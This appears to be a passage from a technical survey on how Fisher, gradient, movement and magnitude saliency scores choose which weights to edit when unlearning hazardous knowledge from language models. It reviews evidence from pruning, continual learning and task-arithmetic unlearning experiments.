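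*FIRM* (Shah, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quadratic formula as a limit instead of a penalty. In its setting, several parties keep their data private and send a server their weight changes and Fisher scores. For each weight matrix, the server looks for the edit closest to the proposed one while keeping $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i d_i^2$ on the retain data below a set limit. With one retain set, the solution acts as a gradual mask that divides each proposed change by $1 + \lambda F_i$, where λ is just large enough to meet the limit. If λ were 1, weight A would keep 99% of its proposed change, D 94%, C 50% and B 9%.

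On Zephyr-7B, the tightest limit raised the general knowledge score from 48.2% to 53.5%, but it also raised the hazardous biology score from 43.0% to 55.1%. Much of the benefit therefore came from forgetting less. When Shah and colleagues compared edits with nearly equal forgetting, the limit helped at some settings.

They also checked whether the sizes of the Fisher scores mattered when the server combined the parties' changes. They kept the same top 10% of weights and replaced the Fisher weighting with equal weighting. At one setting, both versions scored 43.0% on hazardous biology, while Fisher weighting scored 49.8% on general knowledge and equal weighting scored 49.9%. Neither version was consistently better across settings. Both used Fisher scores to choose the 10%, so the comparison doesn't show whether choosing weights that way helped.

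The most direct test of the scores comes from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who added random noise to the weights of a network trained to play the video game Breakout. Noise that was larger on low-scoring weights hurt the network less than noise spread evenly, so the scores did reflect importance. They then confined the noise to weights that, by their Fisher scores, should have had no effect. Performance fell about as much as it had with the noise that was larger on low-scoring weights, so an editor can't assume that changing a weight with a retain score near zero will do no harm.

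One possible reason is that the diagonal leaves out interactions between weights. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* (2025) justifies using only the diagonal by arguing that the other entries tend to be about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as large, where $n$ is the number of weights. But each row has nearly $n$ of these smaller entries. If an edit moves all the weights by the same amount and the interactions have the same sign, they add up to about $\sqrt{n}$ times the diagonal term. Interactions with random signs would mostly cancel, but training pushes weights in coordinated directions.

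### Labels from the model or from the data

The Fisher is defined using a token drawn from the model, but most code uses the token in the data, which gives the empirical Fisher. Kunstner and colleagues point out that, despite its name, this is not a statistical estimate of the Fisher, because the data's labels don't come from the model's distribution.

The yes/no model shows how far the empirical Fisher can be from the true Fisher score. When the model is 99% sure of "yes", its Fisher score is 0.0099. The squared slope is 0.0001 if the answer in the data is "yes", which is 99 times too small, and 0.98 if the answer is "no", which is 99 times too large. The empirical Fisher averages these squared slopes over the data, so it gives the right value only if the data contain 99 times as many "yes" answers as "no" answers.

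On a forget set, passages the model predicts poorly therefore add a lot to the empirical Fisher scores, while passages it has memorized add almost nothing. This can lead the editor to choose the wrong weights, because the goal is to find the ones responsible for what the model has learned.

Fisher scores can shrink almost to zero. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a classifier whose confident, correct prediction left the final layer with importance scores close to zero. In *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), Fisher scores computed after training made the EWC penalty about 10,000 times smaller than the ordinary loss, so the penalty had no effect. The remedy was to compute the scores earlier, while the gradients were still large.

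Drawing labels from the model is a better remedy with some losses than with others. Kunstner and colleagues show that with a squared-error loss, the empirical Fisher goes to zero as the errors shrink but the true Fisher does not. Drawing labels helps less with confident classifiers because their true Fisher also shrinks, though more slowly (in the yes/no model, the true Fisher is 0.0099 and the empirical Fisher is 0.0001).

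*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports that image classifiers and a small regression task stored memorised examples mainly in directions where the Fisher matrix is small. These directions are combinations of weights rather than individual weights. The paper also treats removing memorised data in bulk as a separate problem from unlearning chosen examples. Still, if language models behave similarly, a mask of the highest-scoring weights could miss text that the model has memorised word for word.

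Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared the options in EWC, using small networks that learned to classify images in five successive tasks. On the harder of two benchmarks, the final accuracies were:

| How the Fisher scores were computed | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly, averaging over every possible label | 84.9 |
| Exactly, but on only 500 images per task | 84.6 |
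| One label drawn from the model | 83.8 |
| The label in the data | 83.3 |
| The label in the data, with gradients averaged over batches of 128 | 83.4 |
| No penalty | 69.5 |

Every Fisher version did much better than no penalty. The differences between versions are less certain because each version's accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, which needs a separate gradient for every possible label. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so sampling one token from the model's predictions is more practical. According to Kunstner and colleagues, this takes no more computation than using the token in the data, and researchers may avoid it mainly because software libraries don't make it convenient.

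Unlearning papers generally use the data's labels to estimate Fisher information. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) does this on the forget set and treats a high score as a sign that the weight is important for generating the forget text. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) also presents the squared gradient on data as an approximation to the Fisher diagonal.

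### Squaring before or after averaging

As with the gradient-times-weight score, the order of the steps matters. For slopes of +1 and −1 on two examples, squaring first gives 1 and averaging first gives 0. In general, for $N$ examples with slopes $g_n$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n g_n^2 = \bar{g}^2 + \sigma^2$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average slope and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the slopes across examples. The Fisher score calls for the left-hand side. Squaring the average gradient keeps only $\bar{g}^2$.

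Many programs compute something in between. Standard software combines the gradients of all the examples in a batch, so getting them separately means processing one example at a time. Van de Ven found that Avalanche and PyCIL, two popular continual-learning libraries, square the gradient of a whole batch. For randomly drawn batches of $b$ examples, this gives $\bar{g}^2 + \sigma^2/b$ on average.

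Near a minimum, $\bar{g}$ is close to zero, so batching divides every score by about $b$ and hardly changes the ranking. This would explain why the batched version did as well as the ordinary empirical Fisher in van de Ven's experiments once λ was retuned. On a simpler benchmark, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did.

On a forget set, $\bar{g}$ may be far from zero, so batch size can change which weights the mask selects. Suppose weight P has a slope of 1 on every forget example, while weight Q has a slope of +2 on half of them and −2 on the rest. With a batch size of 1, P scores 1 and Q scores 4, but with a batch size of 64, P still scores 1 and Q scores about 0.06.

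The better ranking depends on the purpose of the edit. If the edit raises the average forget loss by gradient ascent, P is the useful weight, because the effects of moving Q cancel out across the forget set. The squared average gradient therefore suits this edit better, even though it is a poor estimate of the Fisher information. If the aim is to protect the retain set, it is better to square each example's gradient before averaging. The average gradient on the retain set is close to zero for most weights, but moving Q would still disturb the model's predictions on individual examples.

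In *MMUNLEARNER*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) write the Fisher diagonal as the square of the whole dataset's gradient. On a single dataset, this ranks weights in the same order as SalUn's absolute gradient. They score each weight on both the data to forget and the data to preserve, then select weights by the ratio of the two scores. Taken literally, the formula gives a weight a score near zero on the preserved data when the gradients from individual examples cancel, even if the individual predictions are very sensitive to that weight.

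Other unlearning papers differ in which gradients they square. *Module-Aware Parameter-Efficient Machine Unlearning on Transformers* averages the squares of per-example gradients, while the *Lacuna Inc.* entry uses batch gradients. Ataee and Triantafillou give the per-example formula but report a batch size of four, so it is unclear which version they computed. Shah and colleagues, who describe their procedure fully, process one passage at a time but average the loss over its tokens, up to 512 of them, before squaring the gradient. Gradients from different tokens can therefore cancel even in what looks like a per-example score.

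Drawing labels from the model would remove most of this difficulty. Suppose the slopes on two examples are each +1 or −1 at random, depending on the label drawn. Their sum is +2, 0, 0 or −2 with equal probability, so its square averages 2, which is also the sum of the two separate squares. The cross terms cancel on average because the expected slope is zero when labels come from the model. Li, Dangel and colleagues cite a general proof of this. A program can therefore use batches without biasing the estimate if it rescales the result for batch size.

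### Memory and running time for seven billion weights

The Fisher diagonal has one number per weight, so at two bytes per number, a model with seven billion weights needs a 14 GB file, as large as the model in the same format. Shah and colleagues' file for Zephyr-7B was 14.2 GB. Comparing a forget score with a retain score takes two such files, but they can be smaller if the researcher scores only the weights that the edit may change. Shah and colleagues edited one type of weight matrix in three layers, and one set of scores for those matrices would take about 0.35 GB.

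Storing entries beyond the diagonal soon takes a lot of memory. In *Second-Order Information Matters*, Gu, Sultana and colleagues (2024) kept the interactions within blocks of 48 weights and fitted the calculation for a model with 125 million weights on a 16 GB graphics processor. Blocks of the same size would take about 670 GB for a model with seven billion weights, at two bytes per number.

Computing the Fisher diagonal takes one forward and one backward pass per example, and researchers typically use a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Shah and colleagues used only 20 passages per party, which took 16 minutes, while training the party's edit took 38 seconds. At that speed, 1,000 passages would take about 13 hours. Memory use peaked at 38.4 GB, with a second, compressed copy of the model also loaded. A faster program should be possible, since one pass over 512 tokens needs about $2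 \times 10^{13}$ operations, which a current graphics processor can do in under a second. Most of the time probably went on moving and adding up billions of squared gradients.

Li, Dangel and colleagues avoid the extra passes by reusing numbers already produced during training. Adam, the most common training algorithm, keeps a running average of the squared batch gradient for each weight. They used this average instead of the Fisher diagonal in six settings, including pruning, choosing weights to train, and EWC. It performed about as well overall and loaded in less than a second, whereas computing the Fisher scores for EWC took 21 minutes. However, EWC's accuracy on one image benchmark was 61.5% when they used the average without rescaling it, and 75.3% when they rescaled it.

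For a safety edit, Adam's running average of squared gradients could serve at most as a retain score, because it reflects roughly the last thousand steps of ordinary training, not the forget set. Developers also rarely release this average with a model.

Scores computed before an edit can also become outdated during the edit. *AIM* (2026) compared the Fisher diagonals of a model's vision component before and after unlearning, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors are proportional. The similarity was 0.67 to 0.79 on retain data and 0.61 to 0.66 on forget data. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.7 differ by 77% of that length, though the paper calls the retain-side shift modest. Ataee and Triantafillou found a much smaller change of 7% on forget text after one method that edits internal activity, so the drift depends on the model and the edit. Recomputing the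 scores partway through would correct for the drift but require another set of passes over both datasets.

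## Movement scores and the history of training

Magnitude, gradient and Fisher scores describe a model at one moment. A record of the training run shows which way each weight moved and how the loss fell as it moved. Pruning and continual learning each have a score that uses such a record, but someone editing a finished model usually doesn't have one.

### Weights that grow away from zero

*Movement Pruning* (Sanh, Wolf and Rush, 2020) prunes language models while fine-tuning them on a new task. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the weights that were smallest beforehand are mostly still the smallest afterwards. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, therefore removes nearly the same ones whatever the task is. Movement pruning instead gives each weight a score that changes during fine-tuning, and at every step the model uses only the highest-scoring weights.

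It isn't obvious how to train such a score. A tiny change in it usually leaves the mask as it was, so the slope of the loss with respect to the score is zero. Sanh and colleagues used the straight-through estimator, which ignores the mask's cut-off when computing this slope and treats the score as if it multiplied the weight directly. For a weight that is switched on, the slope then equals $g_i\theta_i$, the same product as in SNIP. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of it from the score, so after $T$ steps

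$$S_i = -\alpha \sum_{t<T} g_i^{(t)}\,\theta_i^{(t)}$$

where α is the step size for the scores. The quantity $-g_i\theta_i$ is also the slope term in the deletion formula, so the movement score is a running total of predicted deletion costs, with their signs kept.

Training moves a weight in the opposite direction to its slope, so a positive weight with a negative slope gets larger and its score rises. The score also rises when training makes a negative weight more negative. It falls when training shrinks a weight towards zero.

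Suppose weight X goes from 1.0 to 0.8 during fine-tuning and weight Y goes from 0.1 to 0.3. If only one can stay, magnitude pruning keeps X, because 0.8 is larger than 0.3, while movement pruning keeps Y. Under plain gradient descent with small steps and no mask, the movement score is $\alpha/(2\eta)$ times the change in the weight's square. With α equal to η, X scores −0.18 and Y scores 0.04.

A weight that the mask has switched off doesn't affect the output, so its gradient is zero and it stops changing. Its score still changes, because the straight-through formula estimates whether switching the weight back on would lower the loss. The method can therefore reverse an early mistake. Sanh and colleagues also proved that, for small steps and a smooth loss, the training loss falls when one weight's score overtakes another's and the first weight replaces the second. The proof fails if the score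 uses absolute values.

If an editor fine-tunes a model on the forget set and plans to delete weights, a high movement score marks a weight whose deletion should raise the forget loss. SNIP's score can't identify these weights because it is unsigned. The movement score makes less sense for masked fine-tuning, where zero is not a special value. X's fall to 0.8 may have contributed as much to the new behaviour as Y's rise to 0.3.

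### Credit for the fall in loss

Synaptic intelligence, which Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) introduced in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, treats growing and shrinking weights alike. It multiplies each slope by the step that the weight took, instead of by the weight's value, and adds up the results:

$$\omega_i = -\sum_t g_i^{(t)}\,\Delta\theta_i^{(t)}$$

For small steps and exact gradients, these totals sum over all the weights to the total fall in loss, so each $\omega_i$ is the part of that fall contributed by one weight. X and Y each moved by 0.2, so if X's slope was +0.5 throughout and Y's was −0.5, each lowered the loss by 0.1.

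The method then divides the credit by the square of the distance between the weight's starting and final values, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The reason for dividing by the squared distance is easiest to see for a weight that doesn't interact with others and starts a distance $d$ from the minimum of a quadratic loss with second derivative $h$. Reaching the minimum lowers the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2}hd^2$, and dividing by $d^2$ leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}h$, half the curvature that elastic weight consolidation tries to estimate with Fisher scores. Synaptic intelligence gets this value from gradients that training already computes. Zenke and colleagues use the result in the same kind of quadratic penalty as elastic weight consolidation.

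Later work casts doubt on this explanation of why the method works. Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, pointed out that each step uses the same batch both to estimate the slope and to move the weight. The credit is therefore proportional to the squared batch gradient, which contains an extra term from noise, as batched Fisher scores do. Benzing built one version that removed the noise term by using separate batches, and another that kept only that term. On a benchmark of successive image-classification tasks, the original reached 74.4% accuracy, the noise-only version 75.1% and the version without the noise term 72.5%.

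Benzing concluded that synaptic intelligence approximates the square root of the Fisher score with the Adam training algorithm. Taking a square root doesn't change the order of the weights, so to the extent that the approximation holds, a mask of the highest-scoring weights would be about the same with either score, and the history of training would add little.

### Working from two checkpoints

Computing either score requires the gradient at every training step and a running total for each weight. A developer could record these totals during the original training, but they would mix hazardous biology with everything else the model learned. The editor can instead start a new training run on the forget set, but the model has already learned much of that material, so the gradients may be small or may reflect the style of the text more than its content.

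An editor with two checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, can at least measure where each weight started and ended. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) compared several scores based on these two values, including the increase in a weight's magnitude and the absolute change in its value. The table adds a weight, Z, that crosses zero, and gives the movement score under the same assumptions as before.

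| Weight | Start | End | Final magnitude | Increase in magnitude | Absolute change | Movement score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.18 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Z | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The increase in magnitude ranks these three weights in the same order as the movement score. Absolute change ranks Z first and gives X and Y the same score, which is reasonable if the editor only wants to know which weights the training affected. In small image classifiers, Zhou and colleagues found that masks based on the increase in magnitude worked as well as masks based on final magnitude, and sometimes better.

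The difference between two checkpoints can't replace synaptic intelligence in the same way. Under plain gradient descent, the credit this method assigns to a weight is proportional to the sum of the weight's squared updates, as *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) notes. If a weight rises by 0.1 and then falls by 0.1, both steps add to its credit, but the difference between the checkpoints is zero.

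The difference can also serve as the edit itself. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, took the change in every weight, which they called a task vector, and subtracted a multiple of it from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random vector of the same size left both numbers unchanged, so the direction of the edit mattered. The experiment didn't test which weights to select, because the edit changed all of them.

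Subtraction has worked less well on some later models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain task vectors couldn't remove toxicity from Llama-2-7B without harming other abilities. The paper attributes this to components that the toxic vector shares with vectors for unrelated tasks, and removing those components first gave better results. In *NegMerge*, Kim, Han and Choe (2024) fine-tuned several copies of an image model on the forget set with different training settings. They subtracted changes only for weights that moved in the same direction in every copy, in effect using agreement between runs as a mask.

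The choice of starting checkpoint may matter too. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting the Past* that a vector computed from the final model gives a noisy estimate of what the forget set taught it, because the model has already learned that data. They instead take a checkpoint from before the model saw the data, fine-tune it on the forget set, and subtract the resulting change in weights from the final model. They report that this makes unlearning much more effective. Checkpoints closer to the unwanted data in training work better, but one from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier can still help.

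Developers routinely save such checkpoints, and those of a few open model families, such as OLMo and Pythia, are public. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) reconstructs a missing checkpoint by reversing the steps of gradient descent, but each reversed step uses the loss on the full training set, and someone editing a large language model from outside the developer rarely has that data. Also, if hazardous biology is scattered throughout the training text, only a very early checkpoint would predate it.

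### Scaling the difference for each weight

*Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* combines a checkpoint difference with saliency scores. Its method, PerTA, starts from an original model $\theta_0$ and a model $\theta_{\text{full}}$ that has also trained on both the forget and retain sets. The editor fine-tunes a copy of $\theta_0$ on the forget set alone to get $\theta_{\text{fgt}}$, then computes

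$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{full}} - w \odot (\theta_{\text{fgt}} - \theta_0), \qquad w_i = \frac{|g_{f,i}|^k}{|g_{f,i}|^k + |g_{r,i}|^k}$$

Here $g_f$ and $g_r$ are the gradients on the forget and retain sets, and the paper adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The gradient version uses $k=1$ and the Fisher version uses $k=2$. If a weight has a gradient of 0.3 on the forget set and 0.1 on the retain set, the gradient version subtracts 75% of its difference and the Fisher version subtracts 90%. If the two gradients are swapped, the shares are 25% and 10%.

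The Fisher version squares the average gradient of each dataset, not each example's gradient. Both versions therefore rank the weights in the same order, and the Fisher version only pushes the factors closer to 0 or 1. Using it doesn't test whether a true Fisher score would lead to a better choice of weights.

The main experiments used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, researchers can train a comparison model that never saw the forget set. Forget quality is the logarithm of a p-value from a test of whether the edited model's answers are distributed like the comparison model's, and the best score is 0. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model can complete word for word from its opening, so it should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. The table shows results for Llama-3.2-1B when the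 goal was to forget 10% of the data. NPO+ trains the model to avoid the answers in the forget set while continuing to train it on the retain set.

| Llama-3.2-1B | Forget quality | General utility | Extraction, forget set | Extraction, retain set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before unlearning | −21.4 | 0.599 | 0.706 | 0.737 |
| Never saw the forget set | 0 | 0.591 | 0.059 | 0.746 |
| NPO+ | −4.5 | 0.423 | 0.093 | 0.151 |
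| Whole difference subtracted | −12.5 | 0.451 | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Half the difference subtracted | −2.8 | 0.548 | 0.082 | 0.309 |
| PerTA, gradient | −1.1 | 0.542 | 0.071 | 0.266 |
| PerTA, Fisher | −1.7 | 0.548 | 0.077 | 0.295 |

PerTA clearly beats subtracting the whole difference, but so does subtracting half of it for every weight, which uses no saliency scores. Subtracting half preserved slightly more of the retain set than either version of PerTA, while PerTA forgot somewhat more. If extraction changed linearly between the half and whole edits, an edit that matched the gradient version's forgetting would score about 0.25 on the retain set. The gradient version scored 0.266, so the saliency scores seem to add a little, but most of the improvement in retention comes from making a smaller edit.

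According to the paper, its random control draws each factor between 0 and 1. The results varied widely, with extraction on the forget set averaging 0.228 with a standard deviation of 0.256. A billion independent draws should have almost the same effect as halving every difference and barely vary from run to run. The spread suggests that the code drew one number for the whole model or for large parts of it, which would test the size of the edit rather than the choice of weights. Shuffling PerTA's own factors among the weights would be a better control.

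The paper also tested the size of the difference as a score, dropping the smallest changes (apparently half of them) and subtracting the rest in full. Extraction on the retain set rose only from 0.114 to 0.136. The small changes contributed little to the edit, so dropping them undid little of the damage.

On MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles, subtracting the whole difference lowered knowledge of the forget set from 0.644 to 0.011 and knowledge of the retain set from 0.555 to 0.023. The Fisher version scored 0.385 and 0.464, much closer to the 0.328 and 0.560 of a model that never saw the forget set. In contrast, *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* found that plain task vectors removed almost nothing on MUSE or on hazardous knowledge. The starting checkpoint could explain the disagreement, since PerTA takes its difference from a model that has not seen the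 news articles, whereas MUSE's own version starts from one that has. PerTA also used a learning rate ten times higher on MUSE than on TOFU.

When forgetting 5% of TOFU with Llama-3.2-8B, the gradient version scored 0.882 on retain extraction, compared with 0.521 for NPO+, with nearly equal forgetting. PerTA took about 7 minutes to forget 10% of TOFU with the 1B model, including about 2 minutes to compute the gradients, while NPO+ took 23. These tests all removed material that the model had learned in recent fine-tuning. An editor who wants to remove hazardous biology that a model learned in pretraining may have no clean $\theta_0$ to start from.

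### Movement scores in safety edits

Joniak and Aizawa (2022) came closest to a safety edit based on movement scores in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them*, where they tried to remove gender stereotypes from BERT, an older language model. They froze the weights and trained only the scores, using a loss that penalises links between gendered words and stereotyped ones such as "doctor". Each score applied to a square block of weights or to a whole attention head, a unit that combines information from different words. Because the weights were frozen, the scores accumulated the estimated effect of deleting each block as the rest of the mask changed.

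One version, which pruned weights in 32 by 32 blocks, lowered a stereotype score from 62.8 to 49.5, where 50 means no bias. The average score on a set of language tasks fell from 79.3 to 64.9, and the score on a grammar task fell from 58.6 to 2.7. Ordinary fine-tuning of the middle layers with the same debiasing loss, without pruning, reached a stereotype score of 53.5 and a language average of 74.7. Joniak and Aizawa did use the pruning results to help choose those layers.

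They didn't compare movement scores with any other score or with random blocks. No published work on safety edits appears to make that comparison for individual weights in a language model, so there is no direct evidence on whether movement scores would pick better weights than magnitude, gradient or Fisher scores. A fair test would need to use the same forget set, edit and share of selected weights for every score, and count the extra fine-tuning run as part of the compute used.

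## How well the scores worked in pruning and continual learning

Few studies directly compare saliency scores in safety edits, so most of the evidence comes from pruning and continual learning, where the scores originated. In a typical pruning experiment, researchers score the weights of a trained network, delete the lowest-scoring ones, retrain the rest to repair the damage, and measure accuracy. The final accuracy depends on the retraining as well as the score, and retraining often reduces the differences in accuracy between scoring methods.

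### Image classifiers

*What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues, 2020) collected results from 81 papers and found that the results were hardly comparable. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common combination appeared in only 22 papers. A quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any other pruning method. Even among papers that used magnitude scores, differences in implementation and retraining changed accuracy nearly as much as switching to another pruning method did.

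Blalock's team then pruned more than 800 networks with the same code. Magnitude generally gave more accurate networks than gradient-times-weight, and random deletion did worst. On one network, however, gradient-times-weight did best until pruning had removed about 90% of the weights. Gradient-times-weight could also be unstable. When the team kept one weight in 16, accuracy was 88% with one random seed and 61% with another, because the scores came from a different batch of images for each seed. Anyone who uses a gradient score to choose which weights to edit should therefore check that it selects similar weights when the batch changes.

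*WoodFisher* tested Fisher-based scores with and without retraining. Its method follows Optimal Brain Surgeon but replaces the Hessian with an empirical Fisher matrix that keeps the interactions between weights in the same block. The first test pruned an image classifier with about 300,000 weights, without retraining. Scores from the Fisher diagonal alone did worse than magnitude once more than 30% of the weights were pruned, even when estimated from 16,000 examples. WoodFisher, with blocks as large as whole layers, beat the best magnitude method by about 5 points of accuracy at 70% pruned and about 10 points at 80%. Accuracy rose steadily with block size.

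This is a poor result for the diagonal scores that most safety edits use, at least when the edit deletes weights. However, WoodFisher also adjusts the surviving weights, so some of its advantage may come from this adjustment rather than from a better choice of which weights to delete.

The advantage nearly disappeared when the network was retrained between rounds of pruning. The table shows accuracy for a larger classifier, ResNet-50, which scored 77.01% on the ImageNet photographs before pruning.

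| Weights deleted | Magnitude (%) | WoodFisher (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 76.59 | 76.76 |
| 90% | 75.15 | 75.21 |
| 95% | 71.72 | 72.12 |
| 98% | 64.28 | 65.55 |

Optimal Brain Damage has a similar record after retraining. In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) report that it reached 94.17% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a small-image benchmark, with 90% of the weights deleted, against 94.14% for magnitude pruning. With 98% deleted, the figures were 90.31% and 90.83%. On a second network with 98% deleted, Optimal Brain Damage kept 93.49% accuracy, while magnitude pruning fell to 10%, the level of guessing, probably because it had deleted every weight in one layer. When Su's team ranked magnitudes within each layer and used a simple rule to set the share of weights each layer kept, magnitude pruning's accuracy returned to 93.52%.

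### Language models that learn one task

Sanh and colleagues compared movement and magnitude on BERT, pruning its 84 million weights gradually while fine-tuning the model on one task at a time. With more than 70% of the weights left, magnitude did best and lost little or no accuracy, while movement pruning got worse quickly. With less than 15% left, movement did better. The table gives results on SQuAD, a question-answering test. F1 measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. The full model scored 88.1.

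| Weights kept | Magnitude (F1) | Movement (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 78.5 | 81.7 |
| 3% | 54.5 | 76.3 |

A variant of movement pruning that keeps every weight above a fixed score, instead of a fixed share of the weights, reached 79.9 with 3% of the weights left. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, magnitude pruning scored 68.9% and movement pruning 76.1%, also with 3% left.

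The results with 3% of weights remaining are the most relevant to a safety edit with a small mask, because they test whether a score can identify the few weights a task needs most. Most pruning tests only check whether a score can identify weights the task doesn't need. But BERT's remaining weights were trained throughout pruning, so the final 3% had been adapting to the loss of the others. The experiment therefore doesn't show that those weights held the task's knowledge before pruning.

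Kurtic, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *The Optimal BERT Surgeon*, applied the WoodFisher approach to BERT with blocks of 50 weights. At the same level of pruning, their method scored more than 2 F1 points above movement pruning, and it could match movement's accuracy with a third as many weights. A related method that kept all the interactions did worse because it needed far more gradients to estimate them accurately. Larger blocks therefore help only if there is enough data to estimate the interactions within them. Kurtic's team also cite evidence that well-tuned magnitude pruning during pretraining can compete with movement pruning, which makes movement's lead over magnitude less certain than the SQuAD table suggests.

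### Large language models

Retraining a model with billions of weights is expensive, so researchers looked for scores that would let them prune without retraining. The main methods were SparseGPT and Wanda, both from 2023. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) recounts that SparseGPT removed 50–60% of the weights from two models with about 175 billion weights in under 4.5 hours, with little increase in perplexity. Wanda came close to SparseGPT's results without updating the remaining weights.

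Wagner, Roux and colleagues (2025), in *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression*, tested whether the choice of score still matters if the surviving weights can adapt. They deleted two of every four neighbouring weights, choosing them by magnitude, Wanda or SparseGPT. They then trained the remaining weights one transformer block at a time (blocks are the model's repeated units) to reproduce the original model's internal activity on 256 samples of web text. The table shows average accuracy on seven multiple-choice or yes/no tests, where guessing would score about 36%.

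| Model | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | Magnitude, then training | Wanda, then training | SparseGPT, then training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 32.3 | 48.3 | 52.9 | 51.3 | 55.3 | 55.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 47.5 | 48.6 | 51.6 | 49.0 | 52.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41.2 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 61.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 51.1 | 69.3 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 69.9 | 69.4 |

Without the extra training, the choice of weights mattered a lot. On Qwen-2.5-7B, Wanda scored 18 points higher than magnitude. Every method deleted exactly half of each small group of weights, so the gap must come from which weights each score picked within a group, not from deleting more in one layer than in another. This is some of the clearest evidence that Wanda ranks individual weights usefully.

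After the extra training, the three methods were almost equal on Qwen-2.5-7B and within a point of each other on the 72-billion-weight model. Wagner's team conclude that the score becomes secondary in large models once the other weights can adapt. But magnitude still trailed Wanda by more than 3 points on LLaMA-2-7B, so size doesn't fully explain the small gaps.

The same reasoning suggests that the choice of score should matter more for a safety edit that only deletes weights than for one that continues training afterward. Two scores that give equal results after long training may still have selected very different weights.

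According to *Small LLMs* (2026), deleting 50% of the weights is the standard setting for this kind of work, and SparseGPT and Wanda both report their main results at that level. These experiments therefore show that a score can separate the lower half of the ranking from the upper half. They give little evidence about the order of the top 1% or 5% of weights, which a small safety mask would use.

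*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) found that the choice of text used to prune LLaMA-3.1-8B affected which abilities the model kept. With mostly mathematical text, the average retention score was 64.6 for Wanda and 71.4 for SparseGPT, compared with 35.5 for magnitude pruning, which uses no text. The choice of text affected SparseGPT more than Wanda. The paper suggests this is because SparseGPT also uses the text to update the surviving weights. Part of the effect may therefore come from that update, so the result is only weak evidence that scores identify the weights behind a particular ability.

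### Shuffling the mask within each layer

A pruning score can work well without identifying which weights within a layer matter. Suppose the first layer of a network needs most of its weights and the last layer needs few. A score that is high throughout the first layer will protect it, even if the score's ranking of weights within that layer is meaningless. To check for this, researchers delete the same number of weights from each layer as they did with the score, but choose them at random, and train the network as before. If accuracy doesn't change, the score was useful only for deciding how many weights to delete from each layer.

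Su and colleagues ran this check on SNIP and two other methods that either prune a network at its initial random weights or reset the remaining weights to those values after pruning. Shuffling didn't lower the final accuracy of any of them. Scrambling the pixels and labels of the images used to choose the weights didn't lower it either, although SNIP's gradients are supposed to carry information about those images.

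They then dropped the scores and deleted weights at random, using a fixed formula to keep a smaller share in deeper layers. With 90% of a ResNet-32 network's weights deleted, this method reached 69.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 70.0% for SNIP. With 98% deleted, it reached 60.1%, against 48.0%. SNIP may have done badly at 98% because it left some layers with only a few weights.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) independently found the same thing in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, on networks up to the size of ResNet-50. Shuffling which weights were removed within each layer left accuracy the same or improved it for SNIP, magnitude and two other scores, as long as they pruned before training. On one network, SNIP could still remove 89% of the weights without losing accuracy, compared with 20% for random deletion spread evenly over the layers and 96.5% for magnitude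 pruning after training.

They also reversed the ranking and deleted the highest-scoring weights. Accuracy fell for SNIP and magnitude, as expected, but stayed the same for GraSP, which is meant to preserve the flow of gradients through the network. This casts doubt on whether GraSP works by preserving gradient flow.

Safety edits start from trained models, where the scores worked better. Shuffling lowered accuracy when Frankle's team used magnitude after training. When they trained the network for longer before applying SNIP, its accuracy improved and shuffling lowered it more. The scores' failure before training therefore doesn't show that they will fail on a trained model. Failure before training isn't inevitable either. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) searches for a mask directly, and its masks clearly beat their shuffled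 and reversed versions on an untrained network.

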